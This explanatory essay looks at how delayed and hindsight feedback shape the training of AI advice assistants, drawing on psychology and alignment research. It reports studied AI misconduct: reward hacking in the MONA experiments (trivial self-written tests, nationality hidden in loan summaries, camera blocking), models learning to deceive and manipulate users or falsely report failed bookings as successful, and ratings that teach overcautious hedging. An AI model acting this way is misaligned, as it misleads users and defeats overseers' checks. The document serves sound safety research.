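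Direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, may report the same experiment, since its topic and wording are so similar. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers in the wider literature, with examples from medicine, the courts, business and sport. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot with the task.

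This bias can lower an assistant's rating even when its forecast was right. Suppose it tells someone that a new job has a 20% chance of going badly, and the job does. The warning signs now seem obvious to her, and she gives the assistant a low rating for downplaying them. Roese and Vohs describe something similar in companies, where managers who blame employees for failing to foresee a problem can make people wary of new initiatives. A chatbot can protect itself most easily by mentioning every possible risk. The transcript then contains a warning about whatever goes wrong, and if nothing does, the extra caveats lower its ratings only slightly. Training would therefore tend to produce hedging, and users would have trouble telling serious warnings from those included just in case.

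Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows with the time between the event and the judgment, as people forget details and remember only the gist. They suggest the best time to judge may be within a few hours of the event. A developer should therefore wait for the result, then ask the user to judge the advice soon after.

### Why might bad advice keep its good rating?

Outcome bias and hindsight bias make people judge advice too harshly when it turned out badly, though other biases can make them judge advice they followed too favorably.

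Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates. Each option had good and bad features, such as a roommate who was good at resolving conflicts but left dirty laundry around the room. Five to 45 minutes later, the students saw a list of features and said which option each had belonged to, or whether it was new. In every scenario, their memories favored the option they had chosen, by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations. They credited it with good features of the rejected option, and in some scenarios with features that neither option had.

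*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews later studies and finds solid evidence that people attribute features to the wrong option in ways that favor the one they chose, but weaker evidence that they distort or selectively forget facts. The effect also depends on how people got the option. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports no such bias when experimenters assigned the option. But in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel told some participants that their personality profile showed the assigned option was in their best interest. As Lind and colleagues describe the results, these people's memories favored the assigned option about as much as if they had chosen it freely, while people who thought the assignment was random slightly favored the option they had not received. A user who takes an assistant's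 advice is much like someone in the best-interest group, because she believes the recommendation was made for her.

The distortion can arise when people look back, not only when they choose. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some participants that they had picked an option they had rejected, and those participants then remembered that option more favorably. A follow-up survey that misstated what a user had done could therefore change her view of it.

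People may also come to like an option more because they chose it. The theory of cognitive dissonance explains this as a way to relieve the discomfort of giving up something attractive. In the classic test, from 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one down. In 2010, critics pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because the first ratings are imprecise. A person who rates two snacks equally and then picks the crisps probably liked crisps slightly more all along, and her second rating may just be more accurate. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies designed to avoid this flaw and concluded that the effect is real. However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a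 large preregistered experiment on risky choices that found no effect.

If users defend the advice they followed, their ratings will distinguish less clearly between good and bad advice. They will also rate advice they acted on higher than equally good advice they ignored. That would reward chatbots for pushing one option instead of setting out several and leaving the decision to the user. But clear facts can overcome this bias, as they did for the buyers in the human study of RLHS. Users can also protect their pride by blaming the chatbot instead of defending its advice. The bias probably matters more for choosing a roommate or a career than for choosing a television, because people can nearly always find something good to say about a roommate or a career.

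### The job she never took

Even a user with a perfect memory and no biases can judge advice only by the outcomes she has seen. Suppose a chatbot has become overcautious and tells everyone with a job offer to stay in their current job. An accountant with an offer from another firm follows this advice. A year later she still has her job, her pay has gone up a little, and she gives the advice four stars. She has no way of knowing that she would be running a department by now if she had taken the offer.

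Some invented numbers illustrate what a model would learn from many users like her. Suppose people who stay have a well-being score of 6 out of 10 after a year, while 70% of those who move reach 8 and 30% drop to 5. Nothing has gone wrong for the people who stayed, so half give the advice four stars and half give it five. People who moved give it five stars if the job worked out and two if it didn't.

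| Advice | Average well-being | Average later rating | Average rating if users could see the other path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Move | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Every person who stayed gives a favorable rating, and training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to keep recommending the worse option. The last column shows the ratings if people who stayed gave three stars on learning that they had missed something better and five on learning that they had avoided something worse, which reverses the order. The ratings from people who moved don't change, because they remember their old jobs and can already compare. This asymmetry favors the status quo in many kinds of advice, because people who make a change know roughly what they left, while people who stay know little about what they turned down.

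Replacing the accountant's opinion with an outcome measure wouldn't help, because her well-being stays at 6 all year and nothing in that record suggests it could have been 8.

### False beliefs that nothing tests

Some false beliefs last because acting on them removes the chance to discover the mistake. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a food is making her ill, she may stop eating it and never learn that it was harmless. Other mistakes come to light too late for the user to report them. If a chatbot tells a man that his will needs no witnesses, in a place where the law requires two, his children may only find out that it is invalid after he dies thirty years later. Like the Claude users who remained convinced of conspiracy theories, he would have praised the chat in any survey.

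A model trained on delayed ratings would learn to avoid only the false claims that users tend to discover. Suppose a reassuring falsehood gets five stars from a user who never finds out and one star from a user who does, while the honest answer gets four. If the chance of discovery is q, the falsehood averages 5 − 4q stars, which beats the honest answer whenever q is below 25%. The false 8K claim would score below the honest answer because most buyers would soon see what they had bought, but the advice about the will would score above it, as would many vague predictions, claims about the distant future and warnings that people heed. A developer who saw the delayed ratings rise would struggle to tell whether the chatbot had become more honest or had shifted to mistakes that users don't notice.

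### What would help?

Evaluators need the facts that were available at the time, but having them doesn't remove the biases. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the physician knew, and Fischhoff's students were told to disregard the result, yet the outcome still influenced both groups. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it.

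Seeing the information a chatbot had helps an evaluator tell a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose one chatbot tells a customer that a television is 8K, although its product list shows 4K. Another chatbot, whose list omits the resolution, tells her that the television may be 8K but that she should check. If she buys it without checking and it turns out not to be 8K, she is equally disappointed in both cases, and only an evaluator who sees both lists knows that the first chatbot lied.

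The best-supported exercise for reducing hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who also had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may decide that the actual result was inevitable. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias. Before asking for a rating, a follow-up survey could use both ideas by showing the user what she had asked for and what the assistant knew, then asking how else things might have gone. Expertise is a less dependable remedy. One meta-analysis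 found less hindsight bias among experts, but a later one with more studies found no difference.

Hiding the outcome is a more reliable way to keep it from influencing a judgment. A user can't forget what happened to her, but a developer can give the chat to someone else, or to a copy of a model that hasn't seen the outcome, and ask whether the reasoning was sound. However, hiding the outcome also loses the main benefit of hindsight. Baron and Hershey note that judging by results is most useful when the decision-maker knows more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. The shop's chatbot fits this description. One solution is to use later evidence to check claims about facts that were already fixed at the time of the chat, such as a television's resolution, and have an evaluator who doesn't know the outcome judge how the assistant handled real uncertainty,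 such as whether a new employer would survive the year.

Developers who use models as evaluators should also check whether the models share these biases. Baron and Hershey's design makes this easy. The developer shows the model the same chat and odds, once with a good result and once with a bad one, and compares the ratings.

When a comparison is missing, the evaluator needs to see what the other options would have brought. Oracle hindsight does this in the marketplace by revealing every product's features. But a job can turn out in many ways, and showing one simulated future for each option would bring outcome bias back in. When Baron and Hershey told people what a rejected gamble would have paid, ratings of the decision shifted by 5 points on the 60-point scale, although a roulette wheel determined the result. Simulating each option a hundred times and showing how often it turned out well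 would let the evaluator judge the odds instead of one chance result.

The format in which the evaluator sees these futures may also affect the judgment. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which an animated reconstruction of a traffic accident more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. They also note that the more coherent a story is, the more inevitable its ending seems. Language models write coherent stories easily, so a plain table of results is probably safer than a vivid account of the accountant's year in her new job.

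If the world model underestimates the chance that a move works out, at 30% instead of 70%, staying will again look like the better advice. A developer could avoid relying on simulation by randomly giving some users more encouraging advice and comparing their well-being with other users' a year later.

None of this would help the man with the invalid will if the evaluator and the world model both made the same mistake he did. Neither would asking him later, however long the developer waited. But a lawyer who read the chat on the day it took place could have corrected the advice.

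## Does rewarding later outcomes give a model reasons to manipulate people?

The lawyer would judge the advice by expertise, before anyone knew how it turned out. Liang and colleagues argue that developers should wait for results, because a person's expectations are easy to influence. Some safety researchers instead want to train AI systems on judgments like the lawyer's. A team at Google DeepMind argues that a system rewarded for distant results has more ways to obtain them, including ways that people would reject if they understood them, such as influencing the person who will judge the results.

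Suppose the shopper talks to the same chatbot all year. In January it tells her that review sites take money to criticize good products. In March it sells her a 4K television as an 8K one. She never looks up the television, and in April she gives the chatbot five stars. The January remark doesn't raise the rating by itself, but it probably kept her from discovering the lie. If training credits everything the chatbot said that year for the April rating, it could teach the chatbot both to discredit reviews and to lie about what it sells.

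Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In the multi-step kind, the model must take at least two steps to get that reward.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase

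reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that, and so on

Training therefore reinforces an early action for what it makes possible later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA adjusts each action to increase only

reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve later outcomes. The overseer can be a person, a research team or another model, but must not base the estimate on what the action led to. The chatbot would get credit for its January remark only if an overseer reading it then expected it to help the shopper.

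Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later events and later rewards. But the agent can still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is. It could also stumble on a harmful strategy whose first step happens to look good.

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

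In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, Gemini typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA version earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

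In the second experiment, Gemini summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored above that limit. Its summaries described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality did not affect its performance.

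The third was a simple grid game in which the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the team's published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

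The researchers designed all three settings to make multi-step hacking possible, and the two with language models last only two steps. The results are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but we can't infer from them how often it would arise when an assistant gives advice.

### Whose foresight does it rely on?

MONA relies on the overseer's prediction, and Liang and colleagues distrust such predictions. If the overseer were the shopper, she would approve of the false 8K claim. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They classify sycophancy as a single-step problem that MONA cannot solve, and they recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers evaluate each step. The overseer therefore has to know more than the user, though for televisions, having the product list would be enough.

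The overseer doesn't need perfect foresight. In the grid game, agents still learned the intended behavior from very noisy approval, as long as training accounted for the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do from that point on, the trained agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert.

A model trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a good strategy that no overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Similarly, an assistant that found an unusual but effective way to repair friendships would not be rewarded for it until an overseer could see why it should work.

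Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a trained model. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the short training may explain most of the low figure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that myopic training greatly reduces the scope for gaming a reward but lowers performance somewhat, and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could probably still detect and fix.

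### What if approval depends on results?

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiments, a frozen model, one that no longer learns, used each summary to make the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned even though training was still myopic. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to tone. In their reply to Liang and colleagues, the team cites this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback.

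RLHS has a similar structure, with a simulated customer in place of the frozen model. However, the outcome score in the loan experiment was wrong, because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. If the score measures what a customer needs, an assistant that steers her toward a high score also steers her toward the right television. Steering is dangerous when the assistant can influence the person and the score leaves out something important. Both were true of the dishwasher sale, where the chatbot steered the customer to the more expensive machine and the evaluator never saw that the customer overpaid.

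### Can later approval be sincere and still the result of influence?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider assistants that can change what their users want. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to keep good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied and would rate the assistant highly, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

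Carroll and colleagues formalize this by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates things. Because the assistant's actions can change that state, "maximize her reward" is ambiguous until someone decides which state's reward function to use.

In another example, Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. Leaving him alone scores zero. If each exposure gets the rating Bob gives it at the time, three of them total +100, so an assistant that maximizes the total over three or more steps will convert him. If Bob's final views determine every rating, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone after a single step.

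Using a person's initial preferences avoids this for Bob but causes trouble for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | Where the objective fails |
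|---|---|
| The person's current ones at each step | Bob, over three steps or more |
| The person's final ones | Bob, after one step |
| The person's initial ones | Derek becomes an unhappy poet, and a Bob who already believes in conspiracies stays that way |
| Those the person would have had without the assistant | Derek |
| Current ones, if the assistant may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, the assistant can only do nothing |
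| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait wins the click, and the loss of trust comes later |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the assistant did nothing | Bob's assistant can only do nothing |

Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose a tutor gets a pupil who dislikes the first mathematics lesson to love the later ones. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat this tutoring like the conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial. It recommends governing influence on preferences instead of trying to eliminate it, because such influence is unavoidable and not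 bad in itself. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when moral preferences shift over time, later choices may reflect better-formed preferences or mere instability, so developers need to know what caused the shift before deciding whether to follow it.

Rewarding delayed judgments of the kind BITE collects is close to optimizing for the user's final preferences, because she looks back with whatever preferences she has by then. Waiting longer doesn't protect against influence if the assistant has had that time to change her preferences. People make errors of memory and judgment without the assistant's help, but training on later ratings could reward it for encouraging those errors.

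### Is a longer horizon always worse?

If the reward covers a longer period, an assistant can learn to influence users in ways that take many steps, and the influence has more time to increase the reward. Suppose an assistant persuades a user to expect less from her friends. The assistant loses ten points of satisfaction at first, then gains half a point in each weekly rating. Over 13 weeks it loses 3.5 points overall, but over a year it gains 16. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple settings where a user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

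A longer horizon can also expose harm that a shorter one misses, if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but fewer once users stop trusting the recommendations, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon doesn't help with Alice, who ends up satisfied, or with Bob, whose high ratings of later exposures soon outweigh his low rating of the first.

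### What did models learn from simulated users?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that models trained for user approval can learn to manipulate and deceive users. Williams and colleagues trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on feedback from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. The models learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their background details and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

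In one setting, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, made a choice, and then continued the conversation, so some of the ratings came after the user had acted. The researchers had made the harmful choice pleasant at first, which could raise the later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would make that choice. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it illustrates that a rating given after the user acts can still come too early to reflect the harm.

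The booking results suggest another limit of later ratings. A traveler who was falsely told she had a ticket would eventually find out, and her later rating would reflect the lie. But when the researchers filtered out conversations that another model considered harmful, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Those users would not find a ticket missing, so their later ratings probably wouldn't reflect the manipulation.

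Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found more varied results in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of three of these settings, where half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. The therapist role seems to have made larger models more cautious, but they were also better at detecting a need for validation from a user's writing style and exploiting it. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Harmless replies, such as questions to the user, could also score well, so the flawed feedback allowed manipulation but didn't make it inevitable.

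*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models became more dishonest after retraining on conversations that biased users favored than after retraining on those that normal users favored. All of this evidence comes from simulated users, and most of it concerns immediate satisfaction. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. The claim that longer horizons produce more manipulation of users therefore rests mostly on theory and on the MONA experiments.

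### What can the assistant influence in each design?

"Later feedback" covers designs with quite different incentives. The table compares three of them.

| Can the assistant gain by changing... | Simulated outcome for one answer | Real follow-up rating of one answer | Rewards summed over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the judge learns about the facts? | No, if the world model does not see the chat | Yes, by discouraging her from checking | Yes, repeatedly |
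| what the person does? | Yes, in the simulation | Yes | Yes |
| what the person wants? | Only if the simulated person can change too | Yes, as far as one answer can | Yes, gradually |
| how later conversations go? | No, if the simulation ends before them | Partly, if they affect the rating | Yes, and training gives it credit for doing so |

Suppose the chatbot follows its false 8K claim with "Don't bother checking the manual, it's out of date." In a hindsight simulation, this does not raise its reward, because the world model keeps the resolution independent of the chat and reports 4K anyway. With a real follow-up, the remark could prevent a low rating by keeping the shopper from finding out. If rewards are summed over months, the chatbot could also spend several conversations persuading her that resolution hardly matters, and then even an accurate report of 4K would not lower its reward.

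*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes a version of the third design that would track how people change over long periods, for example whether they lose skills, and turn these measurements into training rewards or constraints. Such a reward could discourage dependence if the measurements detected it. But if it included how understood people feel, it could favor flattery, since that feeling grew faster with the flattering chatbot in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Developers could instead use the measurements only to detect harm. Training would then give the assistant no incentive to manipulate them, although developers would restore some of that incentive if they kept choosing the version that scored best.

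Recommendation systems are already starting to use rewards for later outcomes. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model filters out overexposed categories and reinforcement learning picks items to sustain engagement and satisfaction. Offering more variety is a benign way to keep people satisfied, but a system could earn the same reward by lowering their expectations.

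### When does a designer have to choose?

The two safety arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can choose how long to wait for evidence separately from how many actions share the reward. The developer can wait a year to learn whether one answer was correct, then apply the reward only to that answer. If the evidence concerns a fact the assistant could not affect, such as the resolution of a television or the number of witnesses a will requires, this corrects the overseer's mistakes without rewarding a long plan.

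Developers can also use outcomes to educate overseers. Lawyers who see which wills fail will be better at judging later ones, even if no assistant is rewarded based on those failures. Teaching overseers this way weakens the link between the assistant's actions and its reward but doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that skilled forecasters might learn to predict a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack. An overseer who learned from satisfaction surveys could come to approve of flattery in the same way.

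Choosing between training on results and training on approval is harder when the value of advice becomes clear only over months of contact and nobody can predict which advice will work, as may be true of support after a bereavement. A model trained on results could discover ways to help that no expert would have thought of, but it could also learn to influence people in ways that experts would have ruled out. Training on approval makes both less likely.

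For now, the evidence favors judging each answer in hindsight and applying the resulting reward only to that answer. Flattery and false claims within one conversation are well documented, and MONA does not address them. Summing rewards over months would introduce the risk that MONA was designed to avoid, and none of these experiments shows that doing so improves advice. The case for relying on an informed overseer grows stronger as assistants remember more about their users and talk to them more often, because each answer then has more chances to affect the next judgment.

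## How much does slow and noisy feedback cost?

Developers who judge an answer in hindsight need real results, which are often a poor guide to the answer's quality. A result may arrive after the developer has replaced the model, or depend more on luck than on the advice. The conversation may also be only one of many influences on the result, and good and bad advice may lead to such similar results that only a large study could distinguish them. Simulated outcomes avoid most of these problems, so the severity of the problems helps determine how much inaccuracy to accept in a simulation.

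### Which model does a late rating describe?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, so the first two each had a successor after about two months. These dates come from 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together went from one major release every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026.

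Many customers switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, little of that traffic remains by the time slow results come in. The last column of the table below assumes a new Opus model every two months.

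| Time until the rating | Traffic still on the rated model | New Opus models since |
|---|---|---|
| 44 hours (the average in the BITE trial) | 97% | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 71% | 0 |
| 3 months | 22% | 1 |
| 6 months | 5% | 3 |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 6 |

Vercel's customers are mostly software teams, who may switch models sooner than other people. Old models also stay available for longer than these figures suggest. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company would not retire Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, before August 2026. But a developer who learns in March what went wrong in September will usually be working on a newer model. Some developers may try to predict late outcomes from early data instead of waiting.

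A reward model trained on ratings of an old model's answers scores a new model's answers poorly, because it is accurate mainly on answers like those people rated. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unless the reward model can capture human preferences exactly, even unlimited ratings of the old answers generally won't produce the reward model that best fits the new ones.

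Their remedy, importance weighting, makes an old comparison between answers A and B count for more if the new assistant is more likely to give those answers:

weight = (π_new(A) × π_new(B)) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B))

If the new assistant is twice as likely to give answer A and three times as likely to give answer B, the comparison counts six times. The method comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's error on the new answers exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

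4W × R_N + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Here W is the largest weight, N is the number of comparisons, and C is the largest penalty for misjudging one comparison. R_N measures how flexible the reward model is, and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. More comparisons therefore tighten the guarantee, but offsetting a doubling of W requires four times as many.

W can become very large for long answers. If the new assistant is 2% more likely to choose each of the 200 words in an answer, the whole answer becomes 52 times as likely, and a comparison between two such answers gets about 2,750 times the weight. Raising the weights to a power below one reduces the noise but adds some bias. In tests on summaries and chatbot replies, Ackermann and colleagues got better results this way than with standard RLHF or DPO. Those tests covered the drift within one training run, and a new generation of models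 would probably produce far more extreme weights.

The theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also supports collecting comparisons close to what the current model writes. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found in experiments that a model's own answers were not always its best training data, which suggests that the variety and quality of the answers matter too. Some lessons also remain useful when the model changes. If a follow-up reveals that a will needed two witnesses, that fact is as useful for correcting a newer assistant as for correcting the one that gave the advice.

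Waiting for results does more harm if the advice changes in the meantime. Suppose 1,000 users a day ask an assistant the same question. Half get advice that works 70% of the time and half get advice that works 50% of the time, and the developer doesn't know which is better. Every day, 100 people fail who would have succeeded with the better advice. If results take 90 days, that makes 9,000 avoidable failures before the developer learns anything. If the advice stays the same, the developer goes through this wait only once, because new results arrive daily after the first 90 days. But if a new model changed the advice every 60 days, the developer would always be learning about advice the assistant no longer gave.

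### How many results does it take to outweigh luck?

Even after the results arrive, a single pair of them is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss for telling which advice was better. If the better advice succeeds 70% of the time and the worse advice 50%, and one person follows each, the better advice alone succeeds in 35% of cases (0.7 × 0.5) and the worse advice alone in 15% (0.3 × 0.5). In the remaining 50%, both succeed or both fail. If we split those ties evenly, the results rank the advice correctly 60% of the time.

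Single pairs of results give a weak training signal if they favor the better advice only 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 points, the natural logarithm of 60/40. An expert who picked the better advice 95% of the time would produce a gap of 2.94. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each piece of advice half the time, and β, the penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior, is 0.5. Training on single pairs of results would raise the better advice's share to 69%, while training on the expert's choices would raise it to 99.7%. The developer could lower β to compensate, but that would also magnify the effect of the reward model's errors.

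Larger groups help a lot at first. With ten people following each piece of advice, the better advice comes out ahead about 82% of the time, and with 31 following each, about 95% of the time. The number of people needed rises steeply as the two pieces of advice get closer in quality. If they succeeded 70% and 65% of the time, reaching 95% would take about 470 people for each. Few users ask exactly the same question, so a reward model has to pool results from similar questions, and its scores can then reflect differences between users rather than between answers.

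### How large a study does a small effect need?

Well-being is harder to work with than success or failure, because people's scores vary widely for reasons that have nothing to do with advice. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores ordinarily differ between people. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people per group is

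n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group. If only one person in five answers the follow-up, the developer has to contact about 8,000 per group.

| Effect | Size | People per group | Contacts per group if one in five answers |
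|---|---|---|---|
| Right after one chat, a flattering chatbot scores higher for validation and recognizing strengths (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.73 | 30 | 150 |
| Over three weeks, it lowers satisfaction with real social interactions (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.20 | 390 | 2,000 |
| An effect of 0.1 | 0.10 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Over four weeks, discussing emotional topics instead of politics lowers emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | 0.06 | 4,400 | 22,000 |

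A study with 30 people per group could detect the immediate appeal of flattery, but it would take 13 times as many people to detect the effect of flattery on their social lives. A developer with a small budget will therefore find the benefit of flattery long before finding the harm.

Measuring each person both before and after the chat reduces these numbers. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score removes 64% of the variation in the later one, and the 1,600 falls to about 570. This helps explain how Kirk and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.06 with about 2,000 people.

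A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily contact 16,000 of them, but this yields only one comparison between two versions of an assistant. Using this method to compare two answers to each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take more than 500 million contacts. Measuring general well-being is therefore better suited to checking a finished version than to scoring individual answers.

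### What happened to people who followed the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed a hobby or interest. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The researchers followed up two to three weeks later.

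Of the people who discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed the advice they got. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them more, but the flattery may not have been what persuaded them.

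The advice had no detectable lasting benefit. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores in both groups had returned roughly to where they started. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, we can't tell how either kind of conversation compares with none.

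The follow-up also asked for a delayed judgment of whether the advice people followed had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed the advice answered higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, by 1.00 point for personal advice and 0.98 in the hobby group. Followers' well-being also improved more than non-followers', by 0.11 after personal advice and 0.17 after a chat about hobbies. Without the hobby group, a developer might have credited these gains to good personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some participants reported what they thought the researchers expected. A model trained on these delayed judgments could learn to give whatever advice people are most inclined to follow.

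Bad results are just as easy to misread. In each group, about 6 to 8% of people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or had a meaningful increase in symptoms, and the rates were similar whatever they had discussed. A developer who penalized every answer that came before such a decline would mostly be penalizing answers that didn't cause it.

The trial tested a single conversation with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Its results don't cover months of use or people in crisis.

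### Does personalized advice do better?

In the UK trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with non-personalized advice, but people who got personalized advice were still no better off than the hobby group.

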